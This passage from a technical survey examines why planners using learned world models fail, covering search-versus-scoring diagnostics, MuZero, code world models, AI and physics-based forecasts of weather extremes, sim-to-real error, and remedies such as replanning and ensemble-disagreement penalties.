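Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Search or Scoring?*. They borrowed the idea from machine translation, where researchers test whether a program would have chosen the correct translation if its search had found it. They took short stretches of recorded demonstrations and set the final image of each as the goal, so the demonstrator's actions were a known solution. When a plan failed, they compared the predicted cost of the known solution with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates CEM had tried.

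If the planner gives the known solution a lower cost than the plan it chose, the failure is called a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had tried it. Otherwise it is a *scoring failure*, because the planner gave a bad plan a cost no higher than that of a working one. The label depends on which plans are compared. More search might not have fixed a search failure, and a planner with a scoring failure may also have missed good plans.

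The experiment used 64 PushT tasks and DINO-WM, a model that predicts features extracted by a pretrained image network. CEM failed on 20 of the tasks. In 17 of those, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates. Running the candidates in the simulator produced a success in only three of the failed tasks, the same three that the test had labelled as scoring failures.

The result held on recordings the models had not trained on. Search failures accounted for 29 of 34 PushT failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, a related model. They also accounted for 19 of 25 failures in Wall, a navigation task where an agent has to find the door in a wall. This supports Gao and colleagues' reading of Two-Room, a similar task.

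The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. CEM with DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 tasks, and all 67 were scoring failures. The planner might have used a bad measure of distance to the goal, or applied a good measure to bad predictions. To find out which, Jia and colleagues recomputed the cost from the actual final images rather than the predicted ones.

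How well a cost separates successes from failures can be measured by the chance that a random success has a lower cost than a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The Metaworld cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones, so the fault was in the predictions rather than the cost. In one case the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the real plan left it half open. The model's predicted cost was about 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was zero, and about 0.32 for the failing plans that CEM chose.

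The results were similar for two models trained on real robot data and tested in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Their cost functions scored 0.89 and 0.97 on real outcomes but 0.55 and 0.38 on predicted ones. This is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a robot that stood still would have passed 69 of the 90 tasks.

Jia and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the model's errors. Suppose the planner compares N fixed candidates, and its errors are independent of the real costs with a typical size of σ. Then the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most

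2σ√(2 log N)

on average. For CEM's 9,000 candidates this is about 8.5σ. If σ is small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, the planner will pick a good plan whenever it has one, so most of its failures will be search failures. If σ is large, the optimizer's curse takes over. CEM's candidates are not fixed in advance, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that more search should help on PushT and not on Metaworld.

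They tested this by quadrupling CEM's population. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM they rose from 27 to 34, which might be chance but doesn't fit the prediction very well.

Comparing PushT with Metaworld changes many things besides the size of the errors. In their most convincing experiment, Jia and colleagues stayed with PushT and made only the predictor worse, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. The table gives the share of failures that were scoring failures on 32 tasks:

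| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

The task, cost function and search stayed the same, so worse dynamics alone can change the cause of a planner's failures from poor search to poor scoring of plans. JEPA-WM tolerated a greater loss of precision.

Different uses of demonstrations worked best in the two situations. On PushT, starting DINO-WM's search from similar demonstrations solved 80 of 96 tasks, while averaging 30 similar demonstrations and ignoring the model solved 44. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging solved 127, starting the search from demonstrations solved about 100, and letting the model pick one of the 30 demonstrations solved at most 87. Much of averaging's advantage over starting the search from demonstrations came from putting the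 robot's hand in the right final position, which was also the information the method used to find similar demonstrations. A builder who tried both methods would have made the same choice in every setting, so the labels are more useful for explaining the result than for improving it.

The method works only on tasks with a known solution, and all the experiments took place in simulators. The clearest examples of search failure come from two simple two-dimensional tasks.

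### A goal too far away to measure

Jia and colleagues had to shorten the Metaworld tasks before they could diagnose failures on them. The official version puts the goal 100 steps away, but the planner looks only 30 steps ahead, so no candidate plan can reach it. The planner instead has to compare unfinished plans by how much progress they make. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the rollout, even with a perfect predictor.

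*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel (LeWM) on TwoRoom, found that planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested whether compounding error, a natural explanation, caused the drop and found that it did not.

When the model was run forward on recorded actions, its prediction error after 75 steps was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner never planned more than 25 steps ahead, well within the range where the model's predictions were reliable.

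The planner's cost was the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state. This works only if latent distance grows with real distance. Singh encoded images of many positions and compared the two:

| Real distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The cost is nearly flat beyond about 80 units from the goal, and it falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures at 100 steps, the agent ended further from the goal than it started.

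A linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent states almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). When Singh scored plans by the distance between these recovered positions, without retraining the model, success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 88%. He then trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two frames were. When he scored plans by that estimate instead, success rose to 98%, the same as at 25 steps.

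The second cost function estimates distance less accurately than the original. But its estimate is 24% higher for a goal across the room's dividing wall than for an equally distant goal on the same side, which is roughly the information a planner needs. The original's estimate was 4% lower for the goal across the wall.

Accurate dynamics still mattered after this repair. On the original LeWorldModel weights, whose one-step predictions were less accurate, the recovered-position cost raised success from 14% to 70%. The steps-apart cost reached only 34%, even after Singh retrained it on both real and predicted states. He attributes the shortfall to the predictor, whose states drifted away from those produced from real images.

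Singh also claims that long-range success rose across checkpoints as prediction accuracy fell, but his numbers don't quite support this. The least accurate checkpoint did have the highest success rate, at 80%, but the most accurate reached 26%, higher than the 14% of the one in between. The checkpoints also differed in how many past frames they used and how they were trained. These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per checkpoint.

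A plan can also fail because of which predicted state the planner scores. A planner that looks H steps ahead but replans after K < H steps never carries out the end of its plan, yet many planners score only the predicted state at step H. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that scoring the state at step K instead fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom. It was not enough in a maze where the agent has to move away from its goal to reach it. There, the best cost function of this general kind reached 26.5% success, while giving the planner intermediate waypoints raised success to at least 78.8%.

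### When better dynamics help

Better dynamics help most when the planner has already tried a plan that works and its cost function would rank that plan highly if the predictions were right. Metaworld meets both conditions. Min and colleagues tested the second condition on other tasks by scoring 300 candidate plans for LeWorldModel twice, once from predicted outcomes and once from real ones. They then compared each ranking with how close the candidates actually came to the goal. Using real outcomes raised the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT. On the cube task the correlation was near zero either way, which suggests that more accurate predictions won't help there until someone fixes the cost function.

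That last result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' test, in which perfect dynamics did help on a cube task and the plan with the lowest cost usually worked when any candidate did. But the two results use different measures. A cost function can rank 300 mostly poor candidates almost at random and still give the lowest cost to a plan that puts the cube exactly on its target.

Results on PushT also seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues found that prediction errors caused more bad choices than the cost function did, for every model and task they tested. Jia and colleagues found that choosing better among the recorded candidates would have rescued at most three failures in 20. But Lu and colleagues counted a choice as bad if it was noticeably worse than the best candidate, even if it still got near the goal. They also compared only plans that CEM had found, so their test could not detect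 the search failures that dominate Jia and colleagues' results.

Replanning can make up for many second-best choices. On PushT with DINO-WM, extra training cut the share of choices spoiled by bad predictions from 49% to 20%. In full episodes with replanning, success went from 91% to 90%, although the block ended up closer to its goal. Such an improvement may do little for the success rate but might help a lot when a task needs precise placement.

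Fixing one part of a planner can also expose a weakness in another. After Singh replaced LeWorldModel's cost, the accuracy of the model's predictions began to limit which new cost worked. Jia and colleagues found that doubling the distance to the goal on PushT turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures. Whether the dynamics are to blame depends on the rest of the planner and on the task.

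A builder working with a real robot can't substitute the true dynamics for the learned model, but can still use Jia and colleagues' test, with a human demonstration as the known solution. If the planner predicts a lower cost for the demonstration than for its own failed plan, the builder should work on the search. If not, the builder should recompute the costs from the robot's real final camera images. This step requires a number of other successful and failed runs, because the goal image usually comes from the demonstration, which automatically makes the demonstration's real cost zero. If the real costs separate the successes from the failures and the predicted costs don't, improving the model is worthwhile.

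## Learned models compared with exact rules and physical equations

When a learned model's bad predictions spoil an agent's plans, the builder can improve the model or replace it. In a board game, the rules can replace it. For the weather or a moving robot, the replacement is a set of physical equations, which describe the world well but leave a lot out. These replacements are not always better than a learned model. In Go, a learned model did as well as the rules, and learned weather models now beat the leading physics-based ones on many measures.

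### Go without the rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses a learned model instead. It still receives the legal moves for the current position on the board, but beyond that position its search relies entirely on the network and may continue past the end of a game.

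One part of the model turns recent positions into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. Another takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The last part predicts each hidden state's value (the likely result) and policy (here, a probability for each move). In training, the program runs the model five steps along a recorded game and adjusts it to predict the rewards, values and policies better. The model never has to predict what the board looks like, which is why Grimm and colleagues see it as an example of value equivalence.

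From each position in the search, both programs follow the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Q (average result), N (visits) and c play the same roles as in plain tree search, and P is the policy's probability for the move. Because of P, moves that look hopeless to the policy get very little search.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave both programs up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero throughout, though it should have fallen behind if its model had contained errors that a longer search could exploit.

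MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times a human tester's, a record at the time. But longer searches helped much less on Atari than in Go. Scores rose until about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

When MuZero's search overrated a move in Go, it could play the move, lose, and learn from the loss, so training tended to correct the errors that its planning exploited. Most robots lack this advantage. MuZero also had many games to learn from, since its training memory held the latest million. It learned "without the rules" only in the sense that its search couldn't consult them, because a program still enforced the rules in every game.

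### What MuZero's model could not do

Playing well doesn't require a model that is accurate everywhere. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero agents trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. Predictions were good for short sequences and got worse with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents found later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise an improvement when its search finds one.

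He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance by giving every action the same prior probability P. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. Search failed completely on the lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat on the pole, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the policy, planning with the learned model improved on the policy's own choices for the pole and the lander, though by less than planning with the true dynamics did. It did not improve on them in Breakout.

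He and colleagues conclude that in MuZero the policy not only saves time, as it does in AlphaZero, but also keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is accurate. This limits the optimizer's curse but makes the search less likely to find a good plan that is very different from the agent's past behaviour.

These tasks are much simpler than Go, so they don't show that the Go model had the same fault. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined Go on a small 9×9 board, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games, using an extra network trained to turn hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the predicted positions were accurate for several moves and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts went wrong sooner. Some were missing even from pictures of the present, so not all of the blur came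 from the predicted dynamics. Planning made up for many of these errors, but very large searches could make play worse. The study's networks were small and had trained with 16 to 18 simulations per move, against 800 in the original Go work. These differences may explain why the 2019 test showed no such decline.

Later versions of MuZero addressed particular weaknesses. MuZero Reanalyze, from the original paper, searches old games again with the newest network. With a hundredth of MuZero's Atari experience, it reached a median of 731% of the human score, compared with 431% for the best competing method given the same amount. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero among the successors. EfficientZero learns from little data, partly by training predicted hidden states to match those computed from real observations.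 Gumbel MuZero plays Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move. *OptionZero* (2025) plans with learned sequences of actions as well as single actions.

Researchers who have an exact simulator still tend to use it. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), for example, studies agents that must keep acting while they plan. Its planner first runs the exact simulator on the actions already under way, then plans from the resulting state. With a learned model, that starting state would be a prediction, and the plan would begin with an error.

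### Rules that a language model writes down

A program can also learn the rules of a game as code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025), a language model reads a game's rules in English and some sample games, then writes a program that implements the rules. Tree search uses this program to plan. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small language models to write such programs. A model written as code can be exactly right, and its errors don't build up gradually as a neural network's do, but it can leave out a whole rule.

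The usual way to check a program that models a game is to play random games and accept the program if it predicts every step correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) constructs a case where this check fails. In a small board game, an extra rule compares the players' material to decide games that reach the move limit. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, so a program without it can pass the check with a perfect score. Over 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules, a planner using the incomplete program averaged 0.404 points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. When the planner also had the full rules, it averaged 0.495.

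If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, then N random games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The expected harm from relying on the check is therefore

(cost of lacking the rule) × (1 − r)ᴺ.

At r = 0.025, the chance that the rule never comes up is 36% in forty test games and 8% in a hundred. Rarer rules need proportionally more games.

Showing the GPT-5.4 models examples of the missing rule in action didn't lead them to add it. Newer models may do better, since agents that solve ARC-AGI-3 puzzles do work out unstated rules. Changing the test was more effective. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a program misjudged what its opponent was hiding and lost every game, yet passed a check of 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. Builders of any learned model could likewise test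 it on the states that their planner is likely to seek out.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather offers the best-measured comparison between learned models and physical equations, because forecasters can check their predictions worldwide every day. But it compares forecasts rather than plans, and since forecasters don't choose among actions, no search steers the model towards its errors.

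The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physics-based model. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres wide on 137 levels. Data assimilation combines recent observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the present state, and the model then steps the equations for moving air forward in time. These equations are well established, but a computer can solve them only approximately, and the model must use simplified formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states.

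A learned weather model predicts the next weather map from the latest ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in. Pangu-Weather chains networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, which reduces the number of steps. FuXi uses separate networks for days 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15. These models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, whereas a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

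All three trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining historical observations with an earlier version of its physics-based model, so where instruments were sparse, the training data depend heavily on that model. Most learned models also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. If they beat HRES, they do so while relying heavily on physics-based models.

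### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested how AI weather models handle weather outside their training data. They defined records separately for each place and month, using the years 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event.

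Across all weather, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES. On the records, HRES did better than every learned model at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models' predictions have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data, and that physical equations have no such ceiling. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), team member Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

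Even a perfectly trained model would show part of this pattern because of its training objective. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. Forecasting 39°C gives an average squared error of 9, while forecasting 42°C gives 18. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore forecasts the average, 39°C, which is certain to be wrong. If the old record is 40°C, the model never forecasts a new one, although there is a 50% chance of it. Training on absolute error produces forecasts near the median, which makes extreme forecasts less likely in much the same way.

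The shortfall also grows with the size of the record. Suppose that on many days a forecaster knows the true probabilities exactly, a normal distribution around 36°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and always forecasts the average:

| Days that turned out | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|
| above 38°C | 3.1°C |
| above 40°C | 4.7°C |
| above 42°C | 6.6°C |

Picking out the hottest days afterwards is enough to make this forecaster's predictions look worse and worse, even though nothing is wrong with its knowledge. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to argue that the growing error does not prove there is a ceiling.

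But averaging doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES forecasts a single possible future. If that future were a random draw from the distribution being averaged, its forecasts for record days would be just as low on average, with more scatter. Its advantage was also largest at short lead times, when the possible futures differ least and averaging should matter least. So HRES either had more information about these events, was biased towards extremes, or benefited from how the comparison was set up.

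The choice of reference data probably explains much of HRES's advantage on temperature. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of present conditions from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked all the models against the same data. On heat and cold records two days ahead, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were checked against the analysis. On wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with either data set, so Zhang and colleagues' finding holds up better for wind.

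Checking only the days when records fell ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests, in which HRES also scored better than the learned models. But a later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the ranking depends on the score. HRES tends to score better when only observed records count, and the learned models generally score better when false alarms count as well. Most of the learned models' penalties came from missed records, and most of HRES's came from false alarms. No score is neutral here, and one of those used in the paper penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss.

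### Forecasts that give probabilities

A model that predicts a range of possible futures avoids the averaging problem. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to struggle with records too, since they learn from the same history. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's ensemble for 2022. They also tested the ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The results for record heat, checked against ECMWF's analysis, were:

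| | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. It penalises both misses and false alarms. During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave such temperatures a substantial probability.

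The reference data affect these results, as in the earlier dispute. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 and the analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the learned models' lead shrank, and on some measures the physics ensemble did better. They also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. Station readings are probably the fairest test of the three, since neither learned model trained on them directly.

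Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using ERA5 as the main reference. Their score counts both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat records by 18% to 34%. For temperatures at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record, the lead was 55% to 62%. But that comparison includes only 28 observed cases, and the larger lead comes mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases themselves, two of the learned models produced considerably worse forecasts than the physics ensemble.

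The learned ensembles had more difficulty with wind. Two days ahead, three of the four were 16% to 19% better for winds at the old record. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better, while U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse on wind throughout.

These results count against the claim that learned models can't forecast beyond the local record, but they don't show that the models have learned the laws of the atmosphere. 40°C is a record in London but ordinary in Baghdad, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from one place how such heat behaves in another. In a possible example mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. A stricter test would remove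 all comparable events worldwide from the training data and retrain the model.

### The gap between a simulator and a robot

A physics simulator applies the centuries-old equations of rigid-body motion to a robot and its surroundings, but plans that work in the simulator often fail on the real robot. Engineers call this the *simulation-to-reality gap*, and it is model error in a model based on physical laws.

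The braking robot can show how it arises. If friction does all the braking, the stopping distance is

v² / (2μg),

where μ is the friction between tyres and floor and g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The true distance of v²/10 corresponds to a μ of about 0.51. Suppose the engineer doesn't measure the floor and enters 0.7, a reasonable value for rubber on dry concrete. The simulator then predicts that the robot can stop from 6 m/s in 2.6 metres, within its limit of 3. It really needs 3.6, so it hits the wall, although every equation in the simulator is correct. A single accurate test at low speed would have been enough to set μ right.

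Measurement helps less when the simulator leaves something out. Suppose the brakes take a tenth of a second to engage, during which the robot travels an extra 0.1v metres. No single value of μ can reproduce this extra distance at every speed. If the engineer fits μ to test runs at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, the fitted value will be too low, as if the floor were more slippery, and the simulator will predict a stopping distance of 8.8 metres from 8 m/s instead of the true 7.2. This structural error makes the robot too cautious. The robot would be reckless if the omitted effect instead lengthened stops proportionally more at high speeds than at low ones.

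Many experiments that seem to compare physics with learning leave out the difference between the physical model and the real world. Gao and colleagues gave a planner the dynamics of the same simulator that contained the cube it had to move, so the planner had the exact rules, as AlphaZero does. With a real cube, the simulator and the learned model would both be wrong. A fair comparison would use the same search, cost function and camera images for both, and measure how often each planner moved the real cube to its target. It should also include the hours that engineers spent weighing objects and measuring friction, since that time could have been spent collecting more data for the learned model.

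### Building physics into a learned model

Builders can also keep the equations and learn only what they leave out. The benefit is clearest when data are scarce. With one of the three test runs off by 10 centimetres, the free curve a + bv + cv² predicted a stopping distance of 2.9 metres from 8 m/s, but the true distance was 6.4 metres. If the builders assume that friction does the braking, they fit only c in cv². The same faulty data then give a prediction of 6.7 metres, and the planner correctly chooses 5 m/s.

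For the robot with slow brakes, the builders can add a correction to the equation. If they guess that the correction grows in proportion to speed, three accurate runs recover both terms exactly. If they use a neural network for the correction instead, the equation reduces how much the network has to learn, but the network can match the runs between 1 and 3 m/s and still be badly wrong at untried speeds such as 8 m/s.

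The corrected weather ensemble shows the gains from this approach on real data. For each place and lead time, Wessel and colleagues fitted a formula of the form

corrected average = a + b × (ensemble average) + a seasonal term,
corrected variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance),

using two years of past forecasts. Three days ahead, this improved the overall score for temperature by 14%. It also cut the share of heat records that lay above every forecast from around 40% to between 9% and 16%. But it overcorrected, and forecast about 1.4 records for every one that occurred. Even so, a formula with a handful of fitted numbers closed a large part of the gap between the equations and the best learned models.

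Physics can also enter through the training data. Climate models can simulate plausible heatwaves and storms more extreme than any on record, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding these to learned models' training data. They note that FourCastNet, another learned weather model, became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. A model trained on simulated events would also learn the climate model's mistakes.

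A more ambitious approach builds a physical law into the network itself. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, argue for models based on Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes a system by its positions q, its momenta p and a formula H(q, p) for its total energy. The motion follows from

rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p,
rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q.

The network learns H, and these equations turn it into predictions. Energy then changes at the rate

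(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

so the predicted motion conserves energy whatever formula the network has learned, apart from small errors in the computer's time steps. Cui and Ma cite earlier work in which such networks generalised better than unconstrained ones on physical systems.

Suppose a weight bounces on a spring without friction. An unconstrained network that makes each bounce 1% too large predicts bounces 2.7 times their true size after 100 bounces, with about seven times the true energy. A Hamiltonian network can't make that mistake because it conserves energy. But if it learns a spring that is 2% too stiff, its bounces are about 1% too fast. After 50 bounces, it predicts the weight at the top when it is really at the bottom, so a planner using the model to catch the weight would miss it.

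Most robots also lose energy to friction and gain it from motors, so Cui and Ma add terms for both, and a learned term for everything else. They acknowledge that friction, contact and soft objects are still difficult. When a gripper closes on a piece of fruit, the forces change abruptly and the fruit may deform or slip. Energy conservation does little to predict which will happen. The learned term would have to predict most of this, and purely learned models already tend to make errors during contact.

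## Planning with a model known to be wrong

Even a model with physics built in tends to make wrong predictions when a gripper touches something, so a robot's builders often have to plan with a model they know is wrong. Most remedies either make the plan depend less on the model or use the robot's mistakes to correct the model. Several of these remedies work only if the robot can survive its first mistake.

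### Replanning and shorter rollouts

Replanning every few steps gives the model's errors less time to grow. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and a stretch factor of 1.1, the bound on a robot's position error reaches 1.4 kilometres after 100 steps without replanning. If the robot measures its position exactly every ten steps and plans again from there, the bound stays within 16 centimetres.

Gao and colleagues, who used tree search to push a cube across a real table, rely heavily on replanning. Their planner discards its whole search tree after each new camera image, so no predicted state carries over into the next plan. It has no separate collision check, so plans avoid obstacles only because the model predicts no movement into them. When the model gets this wrong, replanning has to correct the plan.

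All the planners in that comparison replan, so the comparison doesn't show how much replanning helps. But Lu and colleagues' tests on PushT suggest that replanning can make up for many bad choices caused by inaccurate predictions.

Replanning helps only if a good action is still available once the error becomes visible, and the braking robot at 8 m/s has none. A planner that keeps the same wrong model may also repeat its mistake, such as reaching for a cube again in a way the model wrongly predicts will work.

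The builders can also cut each rollout short and let a critic estimate the reward still to come. If that estimate is off by e after a rollout of H steps, it adds γᴴe to the error in the plan's score. At γ = 0.99, this is 90% of e after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Shortening the rollout therefore makes the score depend less on the model and more on the critic. In theory, the safe-horizon formula gives a maximum rollout length, but builders can use it only if they know the model's error on untried actions.

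Results from Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, show how much can depend on the critic. They ran CEM with 25-step rollouts on two latent models, LeWorldModel and the similar PLDM. They scored each final state either by its latent distance to the goal or with a critic trained to estimate how many steps remained:

| Task | Model | Success with latent distance | Success with critic |
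|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | LeWorldModel | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Reacher, goal 25 steps away | LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Reacher, goal 25 steps away | PLDM | 96.7% | 75.3% |

The critic helped in three of four cases when the goal lay beyond the end of the rollout. On Reacher, where the rollout was long enough to reach the goal, the critic only added its own errors. Shortening rollouts makes planning worse if the critic is less accurate than the model it replaces.

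### Penalties for disagreement

Builders can train several models on the same recordings and distrust them wherever their predictions differ. Two methods from 2020 made this popular for agents that learn from recordings alone. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the largest spread that any of the models predicts for the next state, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL uses a cut-off instead. If its models' predictions for a step differ by more than a threshold, the imagined episode ends there with a heavy penalty. MOBILE, from 2023, compares the models' estimates of value rather than their predicted states, so a disagreement about something irrelevant to the task costs little.

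Suppose the braking robot's builders fit three models to the slow test runs. They are the original straight line, the correct curve v²/10, and a cubic that adds (v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)/60 to the correct curve. All three fit the runs at 1, 2 and 3 m/s to within 7 centimetres:

| Speed (m/s) | Line (m) | Correct curve (m) | Cubic (m) | Disagreement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
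| 5 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 2.07 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.53 |
| 7 | 2.47 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 4.43 |
| 8 | 2.87 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 7.03 |

The planner still uses the line, which predicts a safe stop at every speed, but it now loses λ points for each metre of disagreement. With λ = 1 it picks 5 m/s, the best choice. With λ = 0.5 it picks 7 m/s and crashes, and with λ = 2 it picks 4 m/s. The builders can't find the right λ from the recordings, because the recordings contain no fast stops.

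The method fails when all the models share an error. If the builders instead fit ten straight lines, each to runs with new measurement errors of up to a centimetre, every line predicts between 2.80 and 2.93 metres at 8 m/s. The predictions agree to within 13 centimetres, but all are wrong by about 3.5 metres. Networks of the same design, trained on the same recordings, can also share an error.

Nor does a good score show that disagreement tracks error, since part of MOBILE's success came from keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states.

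Comparing predictions with what happens can reveal an error that all the models share. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies this comparison to a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous actions. The filter adapts to estimates of the model's prediction error as the robot moves, and it improved safety over existing methods in simulation and on hardware. But it has no formal guarantee, and it can respond only after the model makes a measurable error. The braking robot's model makes its first large error at 8 m/s.

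### Planning for the worst case

A planner can also consider a whole set of models and choose the policy whose worst result is best:

maximise over π the minimum over T in the set of J(π, T),

where J(π, T) is the value of policy π if T is the true dynamics. Researchers call this a robust Markov decision process. Engineers apply the same idea in robust control, for example when they design an autopilot to stay stable at every weight the aircraft might have.

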